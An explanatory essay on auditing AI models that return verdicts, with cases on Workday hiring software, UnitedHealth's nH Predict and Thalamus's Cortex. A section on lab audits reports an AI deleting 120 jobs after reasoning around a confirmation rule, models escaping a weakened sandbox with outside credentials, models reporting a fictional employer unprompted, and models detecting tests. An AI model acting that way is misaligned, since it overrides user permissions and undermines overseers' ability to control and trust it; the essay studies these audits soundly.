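# Auditing AI models that return decisions instead of text

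## How does auditing a model that returns decisions differ from auditing one that writes text?

In an AI audit, someone who is able to report a failure checks an AI system against a stated standard, which may be a law, an industry norm or the developer's own claims about the product. Much of the auditing that AI laboratories publish concerns models that write text, such as chatbots. Other models return decisions, such as whether to shortlist an applicant, approve a loan or pay a claim. Employers, lenders, insurers and public agencies use these models to assess people. The output is often a single word or number that goes straight into other software or to someone with a few minutes to act on it.

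In autumn 2023, New York City released a chatbot to help business owners learn which city rules applied to them. Reporters tested it a few months later, and The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reported that its answers on housing, workers' rights and business rules were often incomplete and sometimes dangerously wrong. According to its answers, an employer could take a cut of workers' tips, a landlord could turn away tenants with Section 8 vouchers (a federal rent subsidy), and a shop could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids. Anyone with the rule at hand can check such an answer in a minute, without knowing how the bot works or what other users received. The city added disclaimers and, in February 2026, took the bot down, as The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported.

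Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, a software company, concerns hiring decisions. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring platform, and says they all rejected him. He alleges that Workday's screening software discriminates. The court order in *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) describes one application, for a customer services post at the insurer Unum, which he sent at 12:55 a.m. and which was rejected within the hour. The lawsuit is still undecided. A June 2026 ruling on Workday's motion to dismiss, described by the law firm Duane Morris, was not a final ruling on the merits. The Unum rejection alone doesn't show whether the software discriminated, made an error, or correctly applied a sensible requirement that Mobley did not meet.

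### The basic terms

A *verdict* is a model output that is a decision or recommendation from a fixed set, such as approve or refuse, with no reasons attached. The model usually computes a number for the case, called a *score*, and a cut-off, called a *threshold*, turns that number into a verdict. With a threshold of 70, an applicant who scores 71 gets "approve". If someone raises the threshold to 72, the applicant gets "refuse", although neither the applicant nor the model has changed. A *text generator* is a model that produces free text for a person to read.

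The *vendor* supplies the model, and the *deployer* is the employer, insurer, lender or agency that uses it on people. In Mobley's account of the Unum application, Workday is the vendor and Unum the deployer. The distinction matters to an auditor because a vendor may build the scoring model while each deployer chooses its own threshold. It also matters in court, where Workday argued that it only provided a tool that applied the employers' criteria. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the judge found that the complaint sufficiently alleged that the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

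Auditors also differ in their relationship to the organisation they audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who work for the organisation, external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, whom it does not hire. Regulators, journalists and non-profits can all be third-party auditors, as were the reporters who tested New York's chatbot.

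What an auditor can find depends on access. *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, an earlier version of the same work by Cen and Alur, defines *black-box access* as choosing inputs x₁ to x_N, sending them to the model f, and seeing only the outputs f(x₁) to f(x_N). With *white-box access*, the auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal computation. Gray-box access lies between the two and might include the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs. Cen and Alur consider black-box access necessary for a meaningful audit, but not always sufficient. Mobley had less than black-box access, because he saw one output for each application and could not submit a second version of the same application.

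### Classifiers and language models

Some decision models are purpose-built classifiers. Developers collect past cases with known answers, such as applications that recruiters have already rated, and fit a model that predicts the answer for a new case. Anthropic, an AI company, runs classifiers in front of its language model Claude Fable 5.2 to catch high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology. The classifiers either block a request or let it through, and after a block the user gets a response from an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks than with the previous version. That figure alone does not show how many of the earlier blocks that no longer occur had been mistakes.

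A general language model can also produce verdicts, and it needs only written instructions, not rated examples. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) built such a system using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They gave GPT-3.5, a now-superseded OpenAI model, the job requirements, each applicant's résumé and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers. They asked it for a prose summary and for ratings, including an overall one from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). They then used a cut-off to convert the overall rating into a verdict. As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use such a system.

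The gap between groups depended on the cut-off. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and when a 3 was enough, the groups passed at nearly the same rate. The estimates at the stricter cut-offs are imprecise, but the ratings were the same throughout, so an audit needs to specify the cut-off to define what it is testing.

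An auditor has to look for the decision rule in different places in the two designs. A hiring classifier is trained on past decisions, so an auditor with enough access can ask who made them and whether they were fair. A language model has no comparable list of decisions to inspect, and a deployer can change its rule by rewriting a sentence in its instructions.

### Three running cases

The hiring shortlist is the best-documented case. When an employer receives more applications than its staff can read, software ranks or filters them, and a recruiter sees those that remain. In 2025 the court in Mobley's lawsuit against Workday allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the judge accepted, at that stage, the allegation that the use of Workday's system to "score, sort,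 rank, or screen applicants" was a single policy. Workday had objected that the effect of its tools could vary between employers.

In the second case, a model advises a committee. Suppose a hospital's residency programme, which trains new doctors in a specialty, has two thousand applications and a committee of six. A model marks each application "accept" or "refuse", and the committee sees the marks when it meets. A university admissions office or a bank's credit committee could work the same way. Formally, the committee decides, so an audit of the model covers only part of the decision.

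The third is a rejected insurance claim. A policyholder sends in a bill, and the insurer's model returns "pay" or "reject". A contract states what the insurer owes, which gives an auditor a firmer standard than "the best candidates". If the policy plainly covers the treatment on the bill, one rejection can be enough to show an error. But many claims depend on a judgement, such as whether a treatment was necessary, and in those cases an auditor learns as little from "reject" as from Mobley's email.

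### How laboratories and institutes audit text generators

The oldest method is adversarial prompting, in which a tester disguises requests that the model ought to refuse and grades the answers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past the safeguards, and a prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker plants in material the model will read, such as a web page. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's published account of the model's tests at release, covers both. It also reports single messages and longer conversations separately, and the results can differ. On single messages, Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses slightly less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on tracking and surveillance.

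Reading long conversations takes people a lot of time, and since 2025 laboratories have handed much of the work to other models. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool for this. A researcher writes a seed instruction that briefly describes a scenario and what to probe. An auditor agent, itself a language model, sets up the scenario, plays the user, makes up the results of any tool calls, and adapts each message to what the target model just did. If a line of questioning fails, the agent can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then picks out passages from the transcript, scores the transcript on 36 dimensions such as deception of the user, and writes a summary. Researchers sort the transcripts by score and read the most interesting ones themselves.

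In the first published trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. It ran each instruction with five different auditor models, which gave 555 transcripts per target. In related experiments, some models that could contact outsiders tried to report their fictional employer for conduct that the scenario explicitly described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A reader can see from a single transcript like this that something has gone wrong.

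By July 2026, the scale had grown. For its Claude Opus 5 system card, Anthropic ran about 3,200 investigations per model from about 1,600 scenarios, each of which could contain dozens of separate conversations. One published transcript, in which Claude works on a user's computing jobs, shows both a rule violation and the reasoning that led to it. A system message required explicit confirmation, in the current turn, before any deletion. In its private reasoning, Claude quoted that rule, decided that the user's earlier request to clean up the batch already counted as permission, and deleted 120 jobs.

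Outsiders use these methods too. In 2025 Anthropic ran its auditing agent on its own models and OpenAI's, and found concerning behaviour in simulated settings from every model it tested, though nothing it called egregious. According to Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute has made the auditing tool Petri a major part of its tests for whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to the non-profit Meridian Labs so that no AI laboratory controls it.

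Early versions of the auditor agent asked leading questions and built obviously artificial scenes, and Anthropic concedes that the agent is still imperfect in this respect. A model that detects the artificiality may behave better than in real use. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and its sister version Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, adds that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. These objections mostly weaken clean results. A transcript in which a model deletes 120 jobs without permission is evidence of a fault regardless of who selected it, but a low average score for misbehavior is only as reliable as the scenarios and the judge.

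### The two audits compared

| | Text generator | Decision model |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | The words of an answer, or a whole conversation | The spread of verdicts over many cases, and the scores if the auditor can get them |
| What a failure looks like | A false, harmful or forbidden passage | Similar cases with different verdicts, or a group that passes less often than its merits explain |
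| Outputs needed to see a failure | Often one, though finding it may take thousands of tests | Usually hundreds |
| Can the auditor ask a follow-up? | Yes, in the next message or after a rollback | Not of a classifier; the auditor can only send another case |
| Who is harmed | Usually the reader, or someone the reader acts against | The person in the file, who may never have dealt with the model |

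A hypothetical example shows why the two kinds of audit need such different numbers of outputs. Suppose a model shortlists 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. Of the 60 women it rejects, 50 would also have been rejected at the men's rate and 10 would have been shortlisted. A rejected woman cannot know which group she is in.

The gap can exist even if no file in the pile has an apparent error, and a small sample does not help her much in detecting it. With 20 men and 20 women, chance alone typically shifts the gap between the two rates by about 16 percentage points in either direction, more than the true gap of 10. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, she needs a little under 400 people of each sex.

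The court in Mobley's case also reasoned from a pattern. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse quotes the court as relying on "the sheer number of rejections and the timing of those decisions", and on the allegation that Workday had trained its systems on biased data. This made the claim plausible, which is all a complaint needs to proceed. An audit would need more, because a hundred rejections of one man do not show how the software treated comparable applicants.

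Gaebler and colleagues created eight versions of each teaching application, about 6,400 in all, changing names, pronouns and other details to signal a different race or sex, so that they could compare the ratings. Most of the eight language models they tested rated the women moderately higher than the men on average, and the minority candidates moderately higher than the White ones. An auditor could not have detected these differences from a single rating, such as a 4 out of 5.

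### Where the contrast blurs

A language model can return a verdict with a paragraph of reasons, as the Texas system did when it wrote a summary of each candidate. An auditor can audit that paragraph as text by checking it against the résumé, which would quickly expose a degree the applicant never claimed. But the rating can be skewed even when the summary is accurate, and this check doesn't establish whether the stated reasons reveal how the model reached its verdict.

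The text a model writes can also trigger actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company found minimal real-world impact from the incidents it had identified. Even so, whoever receives such a form gets an entry in a system without the conversation that produced it, which puts them in much the same position as a recruiter looking at a shortlist.

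Audits of text generators also need many test cases to measure how often a fault occurs. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, where most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. One log is enough to show a breach, but not how often breaches happen. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 3.3% and 3.1% is about four scenarios, which is too few to establish which model is safer.

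The judge in an automated text audit is close to a decision model because it reads a case and returns scores, although Petri's judge also writes a justification. In the trial of Petri, Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family. The researchers could check for this bias because five different judges scored every transcript, which produced 2,775 sets of scores for each target model.

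## What happens to a verdict after the model returns it?

A verdict has no effect on anyone until software or a person acts on it. There are usually several steps between the model and the applicant, set up by different people at different times. A change to any of these steps can turn an acceptance into a refusal, even if the model hasn't changed.

### From the application to the letter

Suppose an employer buys a model to screen 2,000 applications for customer service jobs. Other software first reads each résumé and fills in the fields the model needs, such as years of experience and last job title. If that software misreads a start date, it can record one year of experience for a candidate who has six.

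When a language model compares candidates side by side, their order is part of the input too. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five current language models to rank fictitious job applicants, borrowers and patients in groups of four. Being listed first raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average. The effect is small but unrelated to merit, and the order may depend on something as arbitrary as when each application arrived.

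The model returns a score, and software compares it with a threshold and saves the resulting verdict in a database field. If the software saves only the verdict, the score is lost. With a threshold of 0.6, scores of 0.59 and 0.05 both become "refuse", and a recruiter who opens the file can't tell which applicant almost passed. The software also needs a default verdict for applications that the model failed to score. If a programmer made that default "refuse", the software rejects every application it processes during an outage.

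The deployer then applies a business rule, which specifies what should follow each verdict. One employer might email a rejection to everyone marked "refuse" the same night, while another sends those files to a recruiter for a second look. Both could buy their recommendations from the same vendor, such as pymetrics, which assesses applicants through short computer games. An audit of the vendor's model would give both employers the same result, even though only the second employer has a recruiter who could correct a wrong refusal.

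Files that need human review go into a work queue. Recruiters who start at the top and stop once they have enough interviews may never open an application that the model marked "approve" but ranked 300th. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation without checking the file has much the same effect as an automatic rule. Vohra and Ravikiran describe hiring, lending and hospital systems in which software calls a model repeatedly and passes the outcomes on without a person reading every case.

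Finally, the applicant gets a letter or email, often a sentence or two of regret. Its wording determines whether she learns that the employer used a model and how to object. Mobley's rejection from Unum came so quickly, in the middle of the night, that some step was probably automatic, but the timing doesn't show which.

### One model, two thresholds

The threshold's effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the 2,000 applicants are split evenly between groups A and B. The *selection rate* is the share of a group that receives the favourable verdict. The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, which here is group A's.

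| Threshold | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 600 (60%) | 540 (54%) | 54 ÷ 60 = 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) | 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75 |

US regulators have long used a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 is a sign of possible discrimination in hiring. The model would pass that check at the lower threshold and fail it at the higher one, even though every applicant has the same score in both rows. The ratio falls because the higher threshold excludes everyone who scored between 0.5 and 0.6, which is 240 people in group B and 200 in group A.

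An audit can accurately report a ratio of 0.90 at a threshold of 0.5 and still not cover an employer that uses 0.6. The auditor cannot work out the ratio at 0.6 from the verdicts at 0.5, because they show that 540 people in group B passed but not how many of them scored above 0.6. If 360 of them had, the ratio at 0.6 would also have been 0.90. With the scores, she can calculate the ratio at every threshold a deployer might choose. In the Texas teaching applications that Gaebler and colleagues studied, a different cut-off changed which group came out ahead.

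The threshold can also change without anyone editing a setting. Suppose the software passes the highest-scoring applications to recruiters who have time to read 1,140 of them, which makes the effective threshold 0.5. If some recruiters leave and the rest can read only 700, the threshold rises to 0.6 and the impact ratio drops to 0.75.

A deployer can ask a language model to rate applicants one at a time, answer yes or no, or rank several together. Vohra and Ravikiran argue that finding no gap between groups in one format doesn't carry over to the others. Their experiment gives a reason to check each format but no evidence that the results will differ. Across hiring, lending and medical triage, none of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant in any format after they corrected for the number of comparisons. They also had the models return decisions as function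 calls, which are structured commands that other software can execute, and again found no clear gap between groups.

### From a forecast to a refusal to pay

The process disputed in the lawsuit over nH Predict starts with a forecast. When a patient goes from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for daily nursing or rehabilitation, the tool estimates how long they will stay, how much therapy they will need and where they will go afterwards, based on what happened to similar past patients. The tool belongs to naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020. naviHealth manages the insurance side of these stays for members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

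The tool therefore outputs a number of days, and several steps separate that number from a payment decision. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's version of those steps. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date for reviewing the stay. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director, a licensed physician. Coordinators cannot deny care themselves. The medical director applies Medicare's criteria, which include whether the patient needs daily skilled care that only such a facility can practically provide.

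*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs paid premiums for this promised claims-review process and that UnitedHealth substituted nH Predict for it. The news site STAT had earlier reported on internal documents that seemed to show how an estimate could become a limit. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT found that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. On a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average over many patients, staff would have had more room in individual cases but still a reason to end stays near the forecast.

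Gene Lokken, whose estate is the first named plaintiff, entered hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that he was having physical therapy in early July, that appeals followed the denial of coverage, and that his plan did not cover the services he received after the denial. The company denies liability.

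UnitedHealth Group's central reply is that only physicians refuse coverage, and that they decide case by case without relying on nH Predict. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, called the tool a guide to the help a patient may need in the facility and at home (quoted in Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth Group also says that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set review dates, and that since May 2023 they have not used the tool when deciding whether to authorise a stay in advance.

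Even if that account is right, the estimate could affect who gets refused. Suppose nH Predict forecasts 17 days of care for one patient and 24 for another in the same condition, and the coordinator schedules their reviews accordingly. A physician who has never seen either forecast may correctly conclude on day 17 that the first patient no longer qualifies. The second patient might get another week of paid care only because their review came later. To test for this, an auditor could compare forecasts, review dates and refusals for patients with similar medical records, and check whether refusals cluster around the forecast date.

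The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate", according to *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (Mealey's, 2026). No court has found this to be true. The figure depends on what counts as an error. A forecast of 19 days for a 20-day stay is wrong, but it is harmless unless someone uses it to stop payment on day 19.

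Staff headcounts don't show how much human attention a refusal gets. UnitedHealth Group reports a workforce of about 1,500 coordinators for continuing stays and 122 medical directors. It says every refusal of this kind involves a physician, while an approval needs only a coordinator. To learn how long the directors spend on a file, an auditor would need the number of cases referred to them and the time they spent on each. For an insurer's claims as a whole, the auditor would also need separate counts of the payments and refusals that no person opened, because an insurer might pay most claims automatically and still have a person review every refusal, or do the reverse.

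In February 2025 Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the case because the federal Medicare Act overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare followed its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. In March 2026, without deciding who is right, the court ordered the company to hand over more documents. It granted the plaintiffs' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). HMP Global's *It's Getting Hot in Here for Payers* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs may now seek evidence on how the algorithm works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgement.

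By September 2026 the court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs could not yet sue on behalf of other members. In May, Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave them until 31 December to ask for certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. On 1 September, the court's *Minute Entry* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and required both sides to propose other new dates. Georgetown Law's list of filings includes another scheduling order on 18 September, so the trial date may have moved too.

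### A grade on a committee's screen

A model can also influence a committee without recommending anything. Residency programmes read applications from new doctors using Cortex, software made by the American company Thalamus. Medical schools use more than 40 grading scales, and the share of students who receive "honors" in a core clinical rotation ranges from about 5% to 99.9%, depending on the school. Cortex reads the grades from each transcript and displays them with percentiles so that committees can compare applicants from different schools. A grade misread at this early stage can still lose an applicant an interview.

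Some grades in Cortex were wrong at the start of the 2025–26 application season. In *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), Thalamus blamed text-recognition software that had misread poor or misaligned scans. The company said it had promptly fixed the wrong grades, that accuracy now exceeded 99.3%, and that Cortex had always displayed the official transcripts correctly. It also said that it had received ten reports of inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer inquiries, and that it had no evidence that the errors had affected anyone's interviews.

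If 0.7% of grades are wrong, each applicant has seven grades, and errors are independent, just under 5% of applicants will have at least one wrong grade (1 − 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.048), or nearly 100 people in a pool of 2,000. Errors probably cluster at schools whose transcripts are hard to read, so fewer applicants would have errors but some would have several. These figures are upper estimates because Thalamus claims an accuracy above 99.3%.

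The ten reports are weaker evidence of accuracy because a programme can report a wrong grade only after someone has compared it with the transcript. Thalamus says that reviewers found the correct grade in the transcript in every reported case, but reviewers who never opened the transcript would not have found an error to report. An earlier Thalamus page on the tool's methodology listed the analysis of grades "without manual review of a transcript" among its key features.

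The dispute grew in 2026, when WIRED reported on Cortex and on Chad Markey, a medical student who had applied to 82 residency programmes and been repeatedly rejected. Futurism's summary of the report quotes an editorial in the medical journal *Laryngoscope* that said Cortex had "persistent errors" that could harm applicants and programmes. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq adds that physicians at a national meeting had seen grades change on the screen. Thalamus's chief executive reportedly told WIRED that this was a display fault that occurred when a user clicked too fast. If so, the software could have read a grade correctly and still shown the committee the wrong one.

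Markey had taken leaves of absence because of a serious illness, but his record classed them as voluntary or for personal reasons. He suspected that software had scored him lower because of this wording. According to Mondaq, he used AI coding tools to build a system based on Thalamus's patents and ran 6,000 invented applicants through it. Applications that gave the medical reason for a leave scored far better than those that cited "personal reasons".

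This tested Markey's own reconstruction, so it can't establish how Cortex treated him. A company may never build or use what its patent describes. Thalamus denies that it scored or ranked any applicants that season, and says programmes cannot filter, sort or automatically reject applicants by the grades Cortex extracts. Futurism and the Mondaq commentary go beyond the evidence when they treat the software as the cause of Markey's rejections.

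It is unclear how many of the 82 programmes used Cortex. Five told WIRED that they did not, according to Futurism, which puts the number of programmes using it nationwide at about 1,500. In October 2025, Thalamus said that only about 10% of residency programmes had used it to evaluate and select applicants so far that season. Markey later emailed programme administrators and received ten offers. The offers are good evidence that some programmes wanted him once they looked at his application, but a personal email might have won their attention even if no software had been involved earlier. Each programme's logs could provide more evidence if they record whether anyone opened his file, which grades the screen displayed and whether a reviewer applied a filter.

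### When verdicts become training data

After the letter goes out, the deployer usually keeps a record of the case. Developers may use these records, which the old model's verdicts have already shaped, to train the next model.

A simplified nursing care example shows how this could happen. Suppose three equally common kinds of patient need 10, 20 and 30 days of care, and a model that cannot tell them apart forecasts the average, 20 days, for everyone. The insurer stops paying on the forecast day, and patients leave when payment stops. The recorded stays are now 10, 20 and 20 days, an average of about 17. A new model trained on those records forecasts 17 days, so the next stays last 10, 17 and 17 days, an average of about 15. The forecasts keep falling although patients' needs have not changed, and each new model looks accurate when its developers check it against the latest records.

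Real stays would shorten more slowly, since some patients pay for extra days themselves or win an appeal, and careful developers could exclude stays that ended with a refusal. UnitedHealth has said that nH Predict draws on past experience, which doesn't establish that naviHealth retrained it on stays its own reviews had cut short. The plaintiffs are seeking documents about the tool's design that could show whether it did.

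In hiring, the effect depends on what the developers count as success. If they train the next model on how well employees perform, a higher threshold leaves them with less evidence, because the employer has no performance records for the people it refused. A smaller share of that evidence is also about group B, which in the earlier example made up 47% of those who passed at 0.5 but only 43% at 0.6. If the developers instead train the model to predict who made the shortlist, the training data would label the 240 people in group B who scored between 0.5 and 0.6 as bad applicants. The next model would learn from those labels even if the threshold had risen only because some recruiters had left.

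An auditor therefore needs to examine the whole path from input to consequence. She can follow a sample of cases from the original document to the decision letter, noting the model version, threshold, business rules and queue order in force that day. For an nH Predict case, she would need the forecast, the review date, the physician's findings and the last day of paid care. For a residency application, she would compare the transcript with the grade on the screen, then find out what the committee opened before voting. When the deployer changes one of these steps, she has to retest the path from that point, even if the vendor has not changed the model.

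## Why is a bare verdict so hard to check?

An auditor who can follow a case from the application to the decision letter still has to find out whether the verdict was right. A yes or no carries little information, and a wrong verdict looks the same as a right one. Nobody learns how the refused applicants would have done if accepted. A model can also treat groups equally without being able to tell a good candidate from a bad one. Each of these problems has a partial remedy, but the remedies have drawbacks.

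### A yes or no carries at most one bit

A verdict with two possible values carries at most one bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. It carries less when one answer is more common. If a model refuses nine applicants in ten, each verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average, because the auditor could have guessed most of them. A score between 0 and 1 with two decimal places has 101 possible values and can carry up to about 6.7 bits.

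At a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same verdict, so the auditor misses any influence too weak to push an applicant across the threshold. If the model takes 0.04 off the score of everyone with a foreign degree, an applicant who drops from 0.83 to 0.79 still gets "approve". The verdict changes only for people who would otherwise have scored at least 0.50 but less than 0.54.

Many different rules can produce the same list of verdicts. Suppose a model's verdict depends on only three facts: whether an applicant has a degree, has five years' experience and lives nearby. That makes eight kinds of applicant and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for approving or refusing them. If every past applicant had either all three advantages or none, and the model approved those with all three and refused those with none, 64 of the 256 rules fit the records. One of these requires only a degree, and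 another requires only that the applicant live nearby. An auditor with black-box access can tell those two apart by submitting an application from a graduate who lives far away. But a real résumé contains far more than three facts, so she can't test every combination.

An auditor who has only verdicts also needs more test cases to detect a difference between groups. Suppose the scores of groups A and B follow normal distributions with the same spread, and group B's average is lower by a small amount δ, measured in standard deviations. If the auditor has the scores, she can compare the two averages. The noise in each case is one standard deviation, so the ratio of signal to noise is δ. If she has only verdicts and the threshold is at the median, the shift lowers group B's pass rate by about 0.399δ, where 0.399 is the height of the normal curve at its centre. A yes-or-no result with a 50% chance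 has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the ratio falls to 0.399δ ÷ 0.5, or 0.798δ. The number of cases she needs is inversely proportional to the square of that ratio, and 0.798² is 2/π, about 0.64. The verdicts therefore keep about 64% of the information about the shift, and she needs about 57% more cases to detect it as reliably.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 standard deviations at the 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 390 people per group if she has scores, and 615 if she has only verdicts with the threshold at the median. Verdicts lose more information as the threshold moves away from the median. If the model approves only the top 10%, they keep about 34% of the information in the scores, so she needs nearly three times as many people.

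*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025), a study by the hiring-software company Eightfold, compared the company's own model, Match Score, with nine language models on roughly 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The study turned each model's scores into verdicts by splitting them at the median. On those verdicts, Match Score and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were almost level, at 0.753 and 0.749 on a measure that combines the share of selected candidates who were successful with the share of successful candidates who were selected. But on the full scores, Match Score had an 85% chance of ranking a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one, compared with 77% for GPT-4.1. Eightfold has an interest in the result, and the two models may have passed different shares of candidates at their medians, but an auditor with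 only the verdicts would have seen hardly any difference.

Auditors can address this by demanding the scores behind the verdicts. The deployer can easily provide them if the software has kept them, and a language model that answers yes or no can often output the probability it gave to each answer. But scores can also be coarse. In Eightfold's study, a cutoff at the median score passed about 68% of the men and women whom GPT-4o had rated, probably because many candidates tied at the median. Even a precise score doesn't show that the candidate deserved it.

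### A wrong refusal looks like a right one

A rejection email to a good applicant has the same wording as one to a bad applicant. Unlike the New York chatbot's advice on tips, it contains no claim that a reader could look up. To check the decision, the auditor has to open the applicant's file and decide the case again.

Checking a bare verdict means judging the case again, which takes time. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) cites research in which recruiters for software engineering jobs spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. At that speed, an auditor could reread 600 refused applications in about five hours, but she would repeat the kind of hasty judgement she wants to test. At ten minutes each, the job would take 100 hours, and another careful reader may still disagree with her.

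Human decisions have the same problem. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) examined how New York City judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. State law told the judges to consider only whether a defendant would come back to court. The researchers trained a model to predict this from the charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released then missed a court date. Any one of these releases could have been a sensible exception. The researchers could see the pattern only because they had hundreds of thousands of cases and knew which released defendants had missed court.

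Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict what a judge would decide, then released defendants in the order of that prediction. This model did better than the judges. They conclude that whatever else influenced the judges, perhaps mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly added noise. A reader could not have learned this from a single ruling.

An auditor can test the model with cases whose answers she already knows. For an insurer, she could write 100 bills that the policy plainly covers and mix them with ordinary claims. Every rejection among the 100 is an error. This takes little work, but it tests the model only on plain cases. Successful appeals also reveal some wrong rejections, but only among people who appealed.

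Wrong approvals are much easier to find than wrong refusals. An employer notices a bad hire, and a lender notices a missed payment. But when the model refuses a good applicant, she goes to work somewhere else, and the employer never learns that she would have done well.

### Nobody sees how refused applicants would have done

Suppose a model shortlists 400 of 1,000 applicants, and 300 of the 400 prove suitable. The employer knows that 75% of its shortlist was suitable, but not how many of the other 600 were. The model got 900 verdicts right if none of them were suitable and only 300 right if all of them were, so its accuracy could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The share of all suitable applicants that it found could be anything from a third to 100%. A larger pool would not help, because the employer would still have no outcomes for the people it refused.

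Researchers call this problem *selective labels*. A label is the known outcome of a case, and the employer has labels only for the people it accepted. Medicine encountered the problem earlier, and statisticians call the medical version *verification bias*. Doctors tend to order a definitive test for patients who already look ill, so a study of only those patients can misjudge how well a quicker diagnosis works on everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects the two problems and credits a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on verification bias.

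Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their example, a court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if the judge releases him. The difficulty is circular because, as D'Amour explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), the evidence for judging a new system comes from the decision system it would improve on.

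Kleinberg and colleagues point out that outcomes are missing in only one direction. Researchers can look up what someone did after a judge released them, even if the model would have jailed them, but they have no such record for someone whom the judge jailed and the model would have released. Likewise, an auditor of a hiring model can check a proposal to drop someone from the shortlist, but not a proposal to add someone.

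She can be badly misled if she assumes that refused applicants would have done as well as accepted ones with similar files. Suppose recruiters phone the former employers of everyone with a gap in their work history and accept only those with excellent references. Most of the accepted applicants with gaps then do well. A model trained on the résumés but not the references learns that gaps are harmless, and a test on accepted applicants appears to confirm it, even if most of the refused applicants with gaps would have failed. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors makes both the predictions and the evaluation misleading.

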